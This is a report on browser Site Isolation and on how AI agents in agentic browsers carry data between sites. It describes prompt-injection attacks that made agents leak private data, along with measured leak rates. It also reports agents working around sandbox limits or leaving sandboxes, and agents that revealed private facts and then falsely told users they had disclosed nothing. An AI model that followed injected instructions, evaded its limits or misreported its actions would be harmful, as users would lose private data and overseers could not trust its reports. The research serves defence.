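### A separate browser profile

The most important credentials in a browser are usually cookies. Trail of Bits found that agentic browsers commonly attached the user's cookies to the agent's requests, so a malicious page could make the agent fetch private data from another site where the user was logged in.

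Its short-term recommendation was to run the agent's tools in a separate browser, without the user's cookies, history or stored data. Brave, which makes a privacy-focused browser, does this by creating a new profile when the user turns on AI browsing. No cookies, logins or cached files pass between that profile and the user's own. The agent also can't open the browser's internal pages, the kind of page Glazunov used to escape from Chrome in 2012. The feature has been in all of Brave's release channels since May 2026, but users have to switch it on and Brave still describes it as early testing. According to the Frontier Model Forum, some other developers offer a "logged out" mode in which the agent works without the user's credentials.

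An agent in an empty profile can compare garden hoses but can't buy one from the user's account. If the user logs in to the shop inside the agent's profile, the agent can order the hose, and instructions injected into a review could again cause it to order a gift card. The profile still keeps the agent out of the user's bank and email accounts, but it offers no protection within the shop. Neither do the sandbox and the proxy, since the hose and gift card orders are both ordinary requests to an approved address.

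An attacker doesn't need to control the site. Trail of Bits sent a malicious direct message to an Instagram account. When the account's owner asked for a summary of the page, the agent followed the instructions in the message and leaked names and pieces of other conversations. Using a browser profile logged in only to Instagram would not have prevented this, because the message and the other conversations were all on Instagram.

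An agent running in a new profile still needs the browser's own sandbox. Trail of Bits reports that many agentic browsers use versions of Chromium weeks or months behind on security fixes. A prompt injection could send an agent in one of these browsers to a page that exploits a flaw Google has already fixed.

### Approving the exact command

The operating system can tell that a program wants to delete a file, but not whether anyone meant it to. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, put a set of checks between the two, borrowing the accounting rule that nobody should both propose and approve a sensitive transaction. It has four roles:

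- The planner drafts an action.
- The policy gate allows it, refuses it or asks a person, using fixed rules and no language model.
- The executor checks the approval again and runs the action.
- The auditor reviews the log on a schedule.

The agent can submit either a text command or a structured request that names an operation from a fixed list and gives full file paths. With a structured request, the gate doesn't have to interpret shell commands, which can express the same deletion in many ways.

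An approval applies only to the exact bytes that will run, and can be used only once. Jing added both conditions after tests broke earlier versions. In one test, a program was replaced after the gate approved it but before it ran, and two of seven variations deleted a decoy file. None of the variations ran after the executor began checking the program's contents. In another test, an old approval could be reused.

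Jing's benchmark had 313 cases, including 54 normal tasks and 122 attempts to disguise a forbidden command. Five of the disguised commands could never have run, which left 117.

| Configuration | Disguised commands that got through |
|---|---|
| No checks | 98.3% |
| Rules applied to text commands | 43.6% |
| Four roles, with approvals | 30.8% |
| Four roles, with approvals and an operating-system sandbox | 7.7% |

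The sandbox caused all of the last drop. It restricts access based on the file a command ultimately touches, however the command is worded. The complete system also blocked six of the 54 normal tasks (11.1%), mainly because the sandbox prevented writes in places where the gate allowed them.

The 7.7% is less reliable than it looks, because it comes from a model of how the sandbox would behave. Jing then ran 94 of the commands on the real system. Of the 66 that gave a usable result, five (7.6%) took effect. These weren't the five the model had predicted, so the percentages match largely by luck. One of them deleted a file outside the permitted folder, on another disk, which the model had ruled out. More convincing evidence comes from 88 commands that Jing ran with and without the real sandbox. Removing the sandbox let through 45 commands that it had blocked, and no command ran only when the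 sandbox was on.

Jing also had three language models act as the gate and told them to seek approval for anything dangerous. They let through 90% to 100% of a sample of the disguised commands. All of these results count a request for approval as permission, assuming that an unsupervised agent would approve its own requests. An attentive person would therefore have stopped more of the commands.

### Agents that meet a limit

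In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) measured how such limits affect an agent's ordinary work. They gave 12 coding agents 89 tasks, first with no restrictions and then under a strict policy that allowed access only to approved domains, made most files read-only and removed administrator rights. Under the strict policy, every agent's completion rate fell by 7 to 18 percentage points, and every agent cost more to run. The policy made seven of the tasks impossible.

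The agents rarely gave up when the system denied a request. Davidovich and colleagues read 200 restricted runs by one agent and found that almost all of the extra cost came from workarounds, such as building a blocked tool from its source code. These workarounds stayed within the policy, but they show that an agent may look for another route whenever it is blocked. Anthropic says more capable models are better at finding routes that nobody thought to forbid. In 2026, labs including Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that agents had left sandboxes or test environments with no attacker involved.

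A renderer doesn't need to get around its sandbox to display a harmless page, so Chromium's developers could treat any attempt to do so as an attack. An agent, however, may try to get around its sandbox to finish the task its user gave it.

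## How browsers keep web sites apart from one another

An attacker who took over a renderer in the 2008 version of Chrome couldn't easily reach the user's files, but could still act as any web site, including the user's bank.

The attacker didn't have to wait for the user to visit the bank, because the attacker's page could bring the bank's page into its own process by loading it in a frame or a pop-up window. Frames shared their parent page's process. According to Chromium's *Site Isolation Design Document*, when the user clicked a link to another site, the new page usually loaded in the old page's process too, since other windows in that process might still need to exchange messages with it.

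Chrome separates sites through Site Isolation, a design in which each renderer process holds pages from only one site. Google turned it on for desktop users in 2018, after five years of work.

### Two attackers

*Site Isolation* (Reis, Moshchuk and Oskov, 2019) presents a browser design that defends against two kinds of attacker. The first, the renderer exploit attacker, has found a bug in the renderer. A serious enough bug lets this attacker run code in the renderer process, read all of its memory and lie to the browser process, for example by requesting a bank's cookies while posing as the bank's page. Lesser bugs, known as universal cross-site scripting, let a script bypass the same-origin policy without giving the attacker control of the whole process. Glazunov's Pwnium attack began with bugs of this kind.

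Chrome's developers assume that determined attackers will find exploitable bugs in renderer code. Chromium's overview *Site Isolation* counts 56 potentially exploitable ones in Chrome 69 to 73. The number per release wasn't falling, despite years of automated testing and rewards for reporting bugs. The count includes only bugs that somebody reported or the developers found.

The second, the memory disclosure attacker, can read anything in the renderer's memory but can't run arbitrary code there or send false messages. This attacker is weaker but harder to eliminate, because the attack exploits the way processors work, which browser developers can't patch, and needs no bug in the browser.

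### How Spectre reads memory

Spectre, a family of attacks that became public in January 2018, exploits a shortcut that makes modern processors fast. When a program reaches a check whose result isn't ready, such as whether a position lies inside a list, the processor guesses the result and runs ahead. If the guess is wrong, the processor discards its work and takes the other path. But the data it loaded while running ahead stays in the cache, a small, fast memory for recently used data, so reading that data again takes measurably less time.

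A malicious script can make the processor guess wrongly, read a value the script is not allowed to see, and load a memory location that depends on that value. The processor discards the value, but the script can infer it from which location is now faster to read. By repeating this, the script can read through the process's memory. A related family of attacks, Meltdown, exploits the work a processor does between a forbidden read and the error that stops it.

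Researchers showed that ordinary JavaScript could carry out such attacks in a browser. The same-origin policy didn't stop them, because inside a shared process only software checks enforced it, and the processor was executing instructions before those checks finished.

### Three responses

Browser makers first made clocks less precise, since the attack depends on timing. Most major browsers rounded the times they gave scripts to 20 microseconds or even a millisecond and added random variation. They also removed SharedArrayBuffer, which lets parts of a web application share memory, because scripts could use it to build a precise clock. Reis and colleagues doubted that this would work for long. Scripts can build clocks in many other ways, and an attacker can amplify the time difference until a coarse clock is enough. Some attacks don't use cache timing at all. Legitimate applications that relied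 on SharedArrayBuffer, such as AutoCAD, also stopped working properly.

Browser makers also changed the compilers that turn JavaScript into machine code. The new machine code kept list positions within range, even when the processor ran instructions speculatively, or made the processor wait at risky points. These changes slowed some programs by up to 15%. They also had to cover every way of writing an attack, and researchers kept finding new variants. Chrome's JavaScript developers concluded that the approach was impractical.

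Site Isolation moves valuable data to a different process from the script, because a script may be able to read everything in its own process. Reis and colleagues compared the three responses against 11 known variants of Spectre and Meltdown. Four of these variants target data in the attacker's own process, four target data outside it, and three can target both kinds.

| Response | Seven attacks on data in the same process | Seven attacks on data outside the process |
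|---|---|---|
| Less precise clocks | Partly stops all seven | Partly stops all seven |
| Compiler changes | Stops two, partly stops one | Stops two, partly stops one |
| Site Isolation | Stops all seven | Stops none |

The middle column makes the difference look slightly larger than it is, because three of those seven attacks affect only browsers that use certain processor features. The right-hand column shows a real gap. A processor flaw that lets one process read another's memory, or the kernel's, also defeats Site Isolation, so Chrome relies on processor makers and operating systems to prevent such reads.

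Reis and colleagues defend this division of labour. The operating system can keep processes apart, but it has no record of which data inside a process belongs to the bank and which to an attacker. Only the browser has that information, so the browser has to put them in separate processes. With Site Isolation on, Chrome restored the precise clocks and SharedArrayBuffer, and dropped the compiler protections.

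### A page with a frame from another site

Frames were the hardest part of implementing Site Isolation, which lets a single page span several processes. Chrome's rendering code had relied on every frame of a page being in the same process, so that it could move from one to the next in memory.

Suppose a shop at https://shop.example takes payment through a card form from https://pay.example, which it embeds in a frame. Chrome loads the page as follows:

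1. The browser process works out the site from the page's address and loads the page in a renderer that may hold only https://shop.example.
2. When it reaches the frame, the browser process finds that the form comes from another site and loads it in a second renderer. If another tab already contains a page from the payment company, Chrome can use that tab's process.
3. Each renderer receives a placeholder for the document it doesn't hold. Through the placeholder, a script can do the few things that the web allows between sites, such as sending a message, but it can't read the document.
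4. The shop's script sends the order total to the form. The message goes to the browser process, which delivers it only if the frame's site matches the address on the message.
5. Each renderer draws its own part of the page, and a separate process combines the parts on the screen.

If an attacker now takes over the shop's renderer, the card number isn't in its memory, whereas in earlier versions of Chrome it would have been. Site Isolation doesn't protect a site from attacks within its own pages, so the attacker could still replace the real form with a fake one, since everything around the frame belongs to the shop.

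The browser also has to prevent less obvious leaks. It copies some facts about each frame, such as its name, to every process that needs them, but not the frame's full address, which might contain something private. It must also keep the combined picture of the page from every renderer, because an attacker could read the card number from it. An AI agent that works from screenshots does receive that picture. The tool for finding a word on a page had to change too, and the browser process now collects the results from each frame without telling one site's renderer whether another site's frame contained the word.

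Chrome keeps frames from the same site in the same process because pages from one site may need to read and change one another directly. If the payment form contained a frame from https://shop.example, Chrome would put that frame in the shop's process.

### Cross-Origin Read Blocking

Separate processes aren't enough, because a page can still request files from other sites, and browsers have traditionally sent the user's cookies with those requests. An attacker's page could therefore request the user's bank statement as if it were an image. The browser couldn't display the statement as an image, but the contents would still reach the renderer's memory, where either kind of attacker could read them.

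Cross-Origin Read Blocking (CORB) discards certain responses from other sites before they reach the renderer. The browser's network code, which runs outside the renderer, checks for HTML, used for pages, and JSON and XML, used mostly for data. These formats have no proper use as scripts, style sheets or images, except for one XML image format, which CORB lets through. CORB also lets through responses that a site has marked as shareable. Chromium has since added PDF files to the formats it withholds.

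Web servers often mislabel their files. They send many JavaScript libraries labeled as HTML, and blocking these would break the sites that use them. If CORB had relied on the labels alone, it would have blocked 20% of responses, so it reads the beginning of each response to confirm the label. It blocks a file labeled as HTML if the file begins like an HTML page, but lets it through if it begins with JavaScript code.

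Two earlier research browsers, OP2 and IBOS, guessed a file's type from its contents. Their method would have blocked JavaScript files that begin with an HTML comment, which the language allows. CORB tries to skip the comment. In practice it blocks less than 1% of responses, and blocking most of those makes no visible difference to the page.

When CORB can't confirm a label, it lets the response through. This contradicts another of Saltzer and Schroeder's design principles, that a system should refuse access unless something permits it. Reis and colleagues chose this behaviour to keep existing sites working, and they call CORB a best-effort defence. A site's developers can make it stricter by sending a header that makes CORB go by the label alone.

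### Requests that reveal a compromised renderer

Separate processes and CORB protect against an attacker who can only read memory. An attacker who controls the renderer can still send the browser process a false request for the bank's cookies.

Because each renderer now holds only one site, the browser process can check every request the renderer makes against that site, which it couldn't do in 2008. Chrome checks requests for cookies, stored data, saved passwords and permissions such as microphone access. It withholds some cookies from renderers altogether.

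An uncompromised renderer makes the same checks before it sends a request, so the browser process should never receive a request for another site's data. If one arrives, the browser process treats the renderer as malfunctioning or under an attacker's control, and shuts it down. It can also record the event in the system log for a company's security staff. OpenSSH's monitor likewise shut down after a request it should never have received.

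Reis and colleagues describe two ways to build these checks. The renderer can include an origin in its request, and the browser process confirms that the origin belongs to the renderer's site. Or the browser can set up a channel that serves only one site, so the renderer can't specify another. The second is safer because it doesn't rely on developers remembering to check the origin in each request.

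An extension's content script runs in the same renderer as the page, and Chrome used to let it fetch data from any site the extension had permission to access, which was often every site. The browser process couldn't distinguish the content script's requests from those of an attacker who had taken over the renderer, so Google began requiring extensions to make these requests from their own process.

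These checks came later than the separate processes. Chrome 67 turned on Site Isolation for all desktop users in 2018, which protected them against Spectre but not against a fully compromised renderer. Chrome 77 added that protection in September 2019.

### Evidence that it worked

Reis and colleagues reviewed the security bugs reported in Chrome from 2014 to 2018 and found 94 that let an attacker bypass the same-origin policy and access another site's pages. Site Isolation's design makes such bugs nearly useless because the other site's page is no longer in the same process as the attacker's. As in the 2008 vulnerability study, Chrome's own developers sorted old bugs by how a new design would have affected them. Their conclusion holds only if the browser process keeps the sites apart, and it doesn't cover attacks between two origins of the same site.

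In the six months before Site Isolation launched, Chrome received nine reports of bugs that bypassed the same-origin policy. In the six months after, it received two, and Site Isolation stopped both. Eleven reports is a small sample, but the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. If each report had been equally likely to fall in either period, two or fewer would have come after the launch only about 3% of the time.

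It is harder to tell why reports dropped than to confirm that they did. Site Isolation doesn't remove these bugs from the renderer's code. Researchers may have lost interest in them because they no longer exposed another site's data, even though Google still paid for reports of them because they worked on phones. That would be a success, but it wouldn't show how many ways around Site Isolation remained. Researchers did find other bugs in the same period, including 14 that exposed images or media from other sites and five that revealed something about a frame through the timing of events.

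### What it leaves exposed

Research browsers such as OP and Gazelle had separated origins, but Chrome couldn't, because of an old feature called document.domain. It lets a page shorten its host name, so pages at www.example.com and login.example.com can both shorten theirs to example.com and then read each other's contents. In up to 13.4% of page loads, the page changed its origin this way. If Chrome had put the two pages in separate processes, they could no longer have read each other's contents.

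A bug in a neglected part of a company's site can still expose its login page if the two share a registered domain. Administrators and users can give Chrome a list of origins to isolate. Chromium also has an experimental setting that isolates every origin, but it breaks pages that depend on document.domain.

Images, video, scripts and style sheets from other sites still enter the renderer. Scripts and style sheets were never safe for secrets, since a page that loaded one could often infer its contents. Images are a more serious omission, because an attacker who can read the renderer's memory can read a private photo that the page has loaded with the user's cookies. Previously, a page could display another site's image but not read it. Reis and colleagues left images in the renderer because moving them out would have added a lot of complexity and made the browser combine many more separately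 drawn pieces. A site can protect its own images by sending a header that forbids other sites to load them, or by refusing requests that the browser marks as coming from other sites.

The renderer also still enforced some restrictions, which an attacker could switch off there. In 2019, these included the limits a page can place on an untrusted frame, such as forbidding it to open new windows.

### Bypasses

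Google pays researchers who find ways around Site Isolation. In *Site Isolation*, a set of slides for people who want to look for these bypasses, Oskov and Reis point out that the search doesn't require a working renderer exploit. A researcher can use a debugger to make a renderer send false messages and see which ones the browser process accepts.

One of the two examples concerned IndexedDB, a database in which web sites keep data on the user's computer. A renderer's request named the origin whose data it wanted, and the browser process accepted that origin without checking it. A compromised renderer could therefore list, read or delete any site's data.

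The other bug involved blob addresses, temporary addresses that a page creates for content it has made itself. Such an address includes the origin of the page that created it. The browser process checked that origin, but not whether the renderer was allowed to use that origin's data. By giving a false origin, an attacker could get content placed in another site's process and run a script there with that site's rights. Google paid $8,000 for this bug and added the missing check.

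In both cases, the process separation worked, but the browser process trusted a name supplied by the party it was supposed to check. The IndexedDB bug is a good reason to tie each channel to one site, because the renderer would then have had no way to send the false name.

### Chrome, Firefox and Safari in 2026

Site Isolation needs more processes and therefore more memory, which has held it back on phones. The three major browsers are at different stages.

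| Browser | Desktop | Phones |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome | All sites since 2018 | On Android, mainly sites where the user logs in |
| Firefox | Yes, since 2021 | On Android, off in the standard release; a trial covered some sites |
| Safari | In development | In development |

Since 2019, Chrome for Android has isolated sites that users log in to, on devices with at least 2 GB of memory. At first it isolated only sites where the user typed a password, and in 2021 it added sites that use another company's login service. 9to5Google reports that submitting a form on a site now also triggers isolation. Other sites can still share a process. Users who turn on Android's Advanced Protection get full isolation if their device has at least 4 GB, according to Google. Even then, only desktop versions can detect and shut down a misbehaving renderer, according to Chromium's overview. It also says that Site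 Isolation doesn't cover WebView, the component Android apps use to display web pages.

This selective approach protects the accounts that most need it, but only if Chrome recognises them. Chrome could easily miss a site that holds private data without a login, such as a router's settings page on a home network.

On desktop, Chrome has extended the design to extensions, which have had processes separate from one another since Chrome 92.

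Firefox's version of site isolation is called Fission. Firefox 147 on Android adopted the new architecture but left the isolation of web sites turned off in the standard release (Mozilla, 2026). The test version, Nightly, isolated some sites, and users of the standard release could join a trial. Mozilla explained this after the release notes, in January 2026, had announced protection against Spectre with the same safeguards as on desktop. *Site Isolation (Fission) now appears to be active in Firefox on Android* (2026) records that users on a privacy forum took the notes to mean that site isolation was on by default.

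One user in the trial found that different sites still shared a process. Mozilla replied that this was expected, because the trial isolated only sites that Firefox classified as high-value. In September 2026, Mozilla said it aimed to make isolation the default. In November, a user reported that the trial had disappeared from the settings of Firefox 159 and asked whether isolation was now on for everyone.

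Safari is furthest behind. Its engine, WebKit, is getting a design much like Chrome's, with a process for each site and placeholders for frames that run in other processes. WebKit's *Site Isolation* describes three steps: put each site's frames in their own process, fix what that breaks, and then recover the lost speed. In January 2025, the developers were on the second step. Most of the remaining bugs came from code that relied on another frame being in the same process's memory, an assumption that Chrome's developers had spent years removing from their own code. WebKit's developers find these bugs by running their existing tests inside a frame from another site, with isolation off and then on, and comparing the results.

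WebKit's developers have since started working on speed. Niwa (2025), in *[Site Isolation] Add the most basic support for sharing a web process* introduced a "slush bucket", a process in which frames from several sites can run together. An attacker's advertisement could then share memory with another site's frame, so sharing a process gives up part of the protection. Three months later, WebKit added an option to always isolate certain sites, even when others share, similar to Chrome's compromise on Android.

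Jenner (2026), in *[Site Isolation] Update all bots to use `--site-isolation-enabled-by-default`*, describes WebKit's developers switching their test machines in June 2026 to a mode that simulates having Site Isolation on by default, which implies that it wasn't yet the default. The contents list of WebKit's (2026) September announcement of Safari 27.0 has no heading for Site Isolation either, but this is weak evidence because the release contained hundreds of changes.

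WebKit also powers other browsers on iPhones, so its progress affects many people who never open Safari. In 2026, Apple patched a WebKit flaw that let a malicious page bypass the same-origin policy, according to Computer Weekly's *Apple issues first Background patch for WebKit browser flaw*. Without Site Isolation, this kind of renderer flaw can expose pages from any other site in the same process.

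## How AI agents carry data between web sites

Site Isolation keeps one site's pages out of the process that runs another site's code, but an AI agent that visits both sites can still carry data between them. Suppose a user asks an agent to check an order on a shopping site and then reply to a post on a forum. The shop's page enters the agent's prompt during the first task. Each new prompt includes the earlier ones, so the order details are still there when the agent writes its reply. If the agent includes them, the forum receives data that its own scripts could not have read from the shop.

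The browser enforces the same-origin policy throughout, so no script on the forum's page reads the shop's page. The browser gives the shop's text to the agent, which has permission to read it, and later passes what the agent types to the forum, as it would for a user. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen et al., 2026) points out that the policy never prevented people from copying text between tabs, because a person who does that knowingly chooses to transfer it. An agent can make the same transfer without the user knowing.

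### What seven agentic browsers could read

Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested seven browsers with AI agents in late January and early February 2026. They built simple pages about a person called Alice. One page said that she likes cats, and a frame inside it, loaded from a different site, said that she likes horses. They asked each agent which animals Alice likes. If the answer included horses, the agent had read the frame. When an agent didn't do what they asked, they tried at least three times in new chats before recording a "no".

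| Browser | Reads frames from other sites | Reads tabs from other sites | Reads what the user has typed | Types into pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | No | Yes, including passwords | Yes |
| ChatGPT Atlas, ordinary mode | No | Through chat memory | Yes, except passwords | Only by switching to Agent Mode |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission | Yes, except passwords | Yes |
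| Claude for Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes, including passwords | Yes |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords | Yes, except passwords |
| Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No | No |
| Brave Leo | No | With permission | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No | No |

The agents that couldn't read frames from other sites couldn't read frames from the same site either, so their developers had not simply applied the same-origin policy to the agent. Firefox had the clearest limit. Its agent received only the text that a "Summarize page" button sent, which the user could see in the chat and which included no text from frames.

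With some of the other browsers, Roesner and Kohlbrenner couldn't tell whether the software had withheld the frame or the model had declined to discuss it. The difference matters because an attacker's text might change the model's answer, even though it can't change what the software sends. Atlas in its ordinary mode sometimes described frames in early experiments and later stopped, which suggests that the model's behaviour had changed and there was no fixed barrier.

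Atlas in Agent Mode and Claude for Chrome read only the visible part of a frame from another site, probably because they read it from a screenshot. Chrome keeps images that combine content from different sites away from renderers.

### The demonstration on Atlas

Roesner and Kohlbrenner then showed that a page could exploit this access. In Atlas's Agent Mode, text on a test page got the agent to summarize the page, including a frame from another site, and enter the summary into a form that sent it to the page's owner. The attack also worked in reverse, with the frame taking text from the page around it. The reverse attack is more worrying in practice because many pages with private data carry advertisements in frames, while sites that hold private data often refuse to load in another site's frame or don't receive the user's cookies there.

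OpenAI declined the report because it did not include a full end-to-end prompt injection. The objection has some basis, since the demonstration used a simplified injection, and equally simple attempts failed against Claude, Comet and Gemini. But those three agents could also read another site's frame and type into the page, so the attack failed only because their models did not follow the injected text. Roesner and Kohlbrenner therefore say the same-origin policy had become only as strong as the agent's resistance to injection. This is weaker protection than an ordinary browser's, which blocks a forbidden read every time, because a model that ignores an injection once may follow it after repeated attempts.

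An injection could also make an agent act on another site, for example by filling in and submitting a form there. Roesner and Kohlbrenner particularly warn users about Claude for Chrome, an extension that can run its own JavaScript in any page or frame. In one test, it followed instructions from a frame and changed the page containing that frame, although only after the user confirmed.

Brave, Google and Microsoft sent replies that the researchers called thoughtful. Perplexity declined the report, as OpenAI had, and Anthropic and Firefox did not respond, according to the University of Washington, where both researchers work. Microsoft, whose Edge browser was among those tested, funded part of the study through gifts.

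### Chat memory and later product changes

Chat history also carries data between sites. Near the end of the experiments, Comet correctly listed seven animals that Alice likes, which it had collected from past conversations and several pages. Atlas and Gemini also used past chats in this way, though not always reliably.

An attacker could use this memory to plant a false fact without giving the agent any instruction. In an example from Roesner and Kohlbrenner, the user visits a fake bank site that displays a false phone number. The agent may recognize the site as fake at the time, but if it later remembers the number without its source, it could give the user that number as the real bank's. This is data injection in which the agent uses the false data some time after reading it.

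The products have changed since these tests. Gemini couldn't type into pages when the study began, but it gained that ability in late January through Chrome's auto browse feature, so it could then send out data it had previously only been able to read. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI is shutting down its ChatGPT Atlas browser*, reports OpenAI's July announcement that it would close Atlas on August 9 and move its agentic browsing into the ChatGPT desktop app. According to MediaPost's *OpenAI Shutters Its Browser Amidst Major Changes* (2026), some features would go to a Chrome extension. Bonifacic (2026), in *OpenAI's browser isn't dead, it just moved to the ChatGPT app*, describes this as a change of strategy and doesn't think OpenAI is leaving the browser market. The Atlas results don't show how safe its successors are, but any successor that reads and types on several sites in one session will face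 the same problem.

### Trail of Bits' four trust zones

Trail of Bits, the security company that recommended running agents in a separate browser, published a more general account in January 2026. It divides an agentic browser into four trust zones:

- The chat context holds the conversation and the rest of the agent's working state on the user's computer.
- Third-party servers run the model, so any data the agent sends there leaves the user's control.
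- Browsing origins are the individual sites the user visits, each with its own private data.
- The external network is the rest of the internet, including pages and files from attackers.

An agent's tools move data between these zones. Trail of Bits identifies four kinds of movement that can violate the boundaries.

| Violation | Data moves from | Data moves to | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injection | External network | Chat context | A shared document adds false claims to the conversation |
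| Context in | Browsing origins | Chat context | The agent fetches a page from the user's logged-in account |
| Reverse context in | Chat context | Browsing origins | The agent logs the user in to an attacker's account |
| Context out | Chat context | External network | The agent sends a request that contains private data |

The damage depends on which of these an attacker can combine. With injection alone, the testers made an agent tell its user that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the Moon. With injection and context out, they could also extract the conversation. With context in as well, they could first make the agent fetch private data from a site where the user was logged in. In another test, they made an agent infer the user's location from personalized search results and send it out.

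Stealing data this way requires all three properties in Meta's Agents Rule of Two. Trail of Bits' version is more useful for checking a particular product, because a developer can go through the agent's tools and see which boundaries each one crosses.

### The likeness to older web attacks

Trail of Bits compares these attacks to two old problems in web security. One is cross-site scripting, in which an attacker slips a script into a legitimate site's page and the script runs with that site's rights. Prompt injection similarly turns content into instructions. The malicious Instagram message that made an agent leak other conversations resembles stored cross-site scripting, in which the site saves the attacker's text and shows it to other users.

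In cross-site request forgery, one site uses a logged-in user's cookies to forge an action on another. An agent is exploited in the same way when it follows an attacker's instructions to fetch a page with those cookies.

The agent version can do more harm because an agent can read the site's response and pass it on, which the attacker's page generally can't do in an ordinary forgery. The usual defence also stops working. Many sites put a secret value in each form and reject submissions without it, because another site's page can't read the value. An agent that opens the form in the user's session receives the value too.

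Because of this similarity, Trail of Bits proposes extending the same-origin policy to agents by limiting an agent's requests according to which origins it has read. Its account is most useful as a description of what can go wrong. It doesn't report how often the attacks succeeded or name the products, whose vendors declined coordinated disclosure, so outsiders can't check which products were vulnerable or whether their developers have fixed them.

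### How often agents leak data under attack

Wang and colleagues measured the success rate in June 2026 with the SOPBench benchmark. In each run, the user asks the agent to do something on a page that contains private data, such as a bank or pharmacy account, then sends it to a different site for an ordinary task, such as replying to a post. An attacker has placed text on the second page telling the agent to include the private data in what it writes.

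The benchmark pairs 10 kinds of private site with five destinations: X, Discord, GitHub, Reddit and Google Forms. Most of the pages are imitations, so no real user's data was at risk. A run counts as a leak only if the agent writes exactly the data the attacker wanted, so the results leave out partial leaks and paraphrases.

Wang and colleagues tested five of what they call agentic browsers, using six models in total. VisualWebArena, SeeAct and BrowserOS are open-source, and the first two are older research agents. They ran each of these three 100 times on every pairing of sites. They had to operate the other two, Atlas and Comet, by hand, so they ran each pairing only three times. Three runs are too few to show much about any one pairing, but the total across all 50 pairings is more useful.

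With handwritten injections, Atlas running GPT-5.5 leaked the data in 66% of its 150 runs. Comet leaked it in 61% to 67% of runs, depending on which of three models it used. BrowserOS running GPT-5.4 leaked it in just over half, although its developers had warned the model about prompt injection in its standing instructions.

The leak rate depended heavily on the destination site. BrowserOS running GPT-5.4 leaked data in 20% of runs on Reddit and 98% on Google Forms. One likely reason is that an attacker can write an entire form but only one post or comment on Reddit. Forms also exist to collect information, so a request for the user's details looks normal there.

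With OpenAI's older o3 model, the same browser leaked data in 56% of the Reddit runs, compared with 20% for GPT-5.4. But when Wang and colleagues used another model to rewrite each injection repeatedly, keeping the versions that worked best, GPT-5.4's leak rate on Reddit rose to just over half. Nasr and colleagues had found the same weakness to adaptive attacks in defences that looked strong against fixed ones.

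Detectors that look for injected text on the destination page didn't solve the problem either. Wang and colleagues tested five, and none combined a low rate of missed attacks with a low rate of false alarms. One of the better ones missed at most 1% of the hostile pages but flagged between 6% and 44% of the harmless ones, depending on the site. The team's own defence, SOPGuard, tracks where data came from instead.

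### Leaks without an attacker

Wang and colleagues also found leaks when nobody was attacking. They put a page with private data in a frame on another site's page, then asked BrowserOS to summarize the whole page and write the summary in a text box on the outer page. The private data reached the other site in every run with all three models. A page's scripts can read what is in its text boxes even if the user never submits the form.

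The task helps explain the 100% rate. The user asked for a summary of everything on the page, which included the frame, so an agent that left the frame out would arguably have done the task badly. But the user did not ask for data to move between sites, and might not have realized that the frame belonged to a different site.

This result also doesn't mean that agents constantly leak data as they browse. Wang and colleagues found no leaks when BrowserOS visited the private page and the public page one after the other with no injected text. However, they checked only the text the agent wrote, and an agent can also reveal private data through what it clicks.

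### Choices that reveal private facts

*AgentTell* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) studies this kind of leak. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to check their role on a trade union's membership list and then register them for a community event. The event's site lets people register through one of several organizations, including the union, or without one. If the agent registers through the union, the site's log records that choice, and the site's owner can infer that the user belongs to the union.

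The second site contains no injection and never asks for the private fact. The agent types nothing from the membership list, so a check on the text it writes would find nothing wrong. Before either task, the user tells the agent not to reveal personal details or other accounts to any website. Agents that had read the user's affiliation still chose the matching route in 90.3% of sessions.

AgentTell has 20 such scenarios, covering facts such as the user's occupation, subscription and recent life events. Shahriar and colleagues ran six models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, through 9,760 sessions on simple test sites. Agents that had seen a private fact chose the option that revealed it in 61.1% of sessions.

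A control supports this figure. Given the same choices, agents that had not visited the first site chose the general option 87.2% of the time, compared with 31.2% for agents that had seen the private fact. The researchers also changed the fact between sessions and shuffled the order of the options. Agents chose a given option 61.1% of the time when it matched the user and 1.2% when it didn't, so a general preference for certain options can't explain the result.

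The wording of the tasks probably explains some of it. Many tasks asked for the option that suited the user, such as "the resources most relevant to them", which conflicts with the instruction to keep personal details private. A human assistant might also have opened the nurses' page for a nurse. Shahriar and colleagues measured the effect of having seen a fact by subtracting the rate at which agents that hadn't seen it chose the same option. The difference was only 2.6 percentage points for the user's bank, where the task just said to choose a payment method.

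But the wording doesn't explain everything. In another scenario, the user only asked the agent to get through a verification step, and could have received a sign-in link by email. Agents often chose the method they had seen in the user's account settings, and the difference was 72.8 points.

Many agents seem not to have realized that a click can reveal a private fact. In 18.1% of the sessions with a private fact, the agent wrote before reaching the second site that it would not share what it had learned. It then revealed the fact in 56.7% of those sessions. In one, Claude noted that it would not share the user's subscription plan with the new site, then opened the help guide for that plan.

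Users also can't rely on the agent to tell them about a leak. In 34.5% of the sessions where an agent revealed the fact, it said in its final message that it had not disclosed any personal or account information. To find out what a site has learned, users have to check what the agent did there.

### Comparison with leaks that survive process isolation

Ordinary browsers also leak facts between sites without breaking the same-origin policy. For example, a site may be able to tell whether a visitor is logged in elsewhere by measuring how long the browser takes to load something. Sudhodanan and colleagues found attacks of this general kind against all 58 popular sites they tested in 2020, according to Shahriar and colleagues. Site Isolation doesn't stop these attacks because the attacker observes differences in how the browser behaves rather than reading the other site's memory.

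The leaks that AgentTell measures are similar in size to timing leaks, since each reveals one fact from a short list, but they have a different cause. A timing leak comes from the browser's code, so researchers can search for it with automated tests and developers can try to remove it. In AgentTell, every option completes the task in the same way and the agent's choice depends on what it has read, so there is no fault in the browser to find. SOPBench's leaks are larger, because an agent can copy out a whole address or a set of payment details.

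A process boundary around the agent can also fail. Lee, Keum and colleagues found in *Site Isolation is Dead* that an attacker who had taken over a renderer could get false instructions to the agent in all nine open-source browsers and extensions they tested.

Even when that boundary holds, the agent's context window holds data from several sites in one place, like a renderer from before 2018. Chrome responded to Spectre by moving each site's data into a different process. An agent could similarly start each site with an empty context, but then it could not compare prices at two shops or copy an appointment from an email into a calendar.

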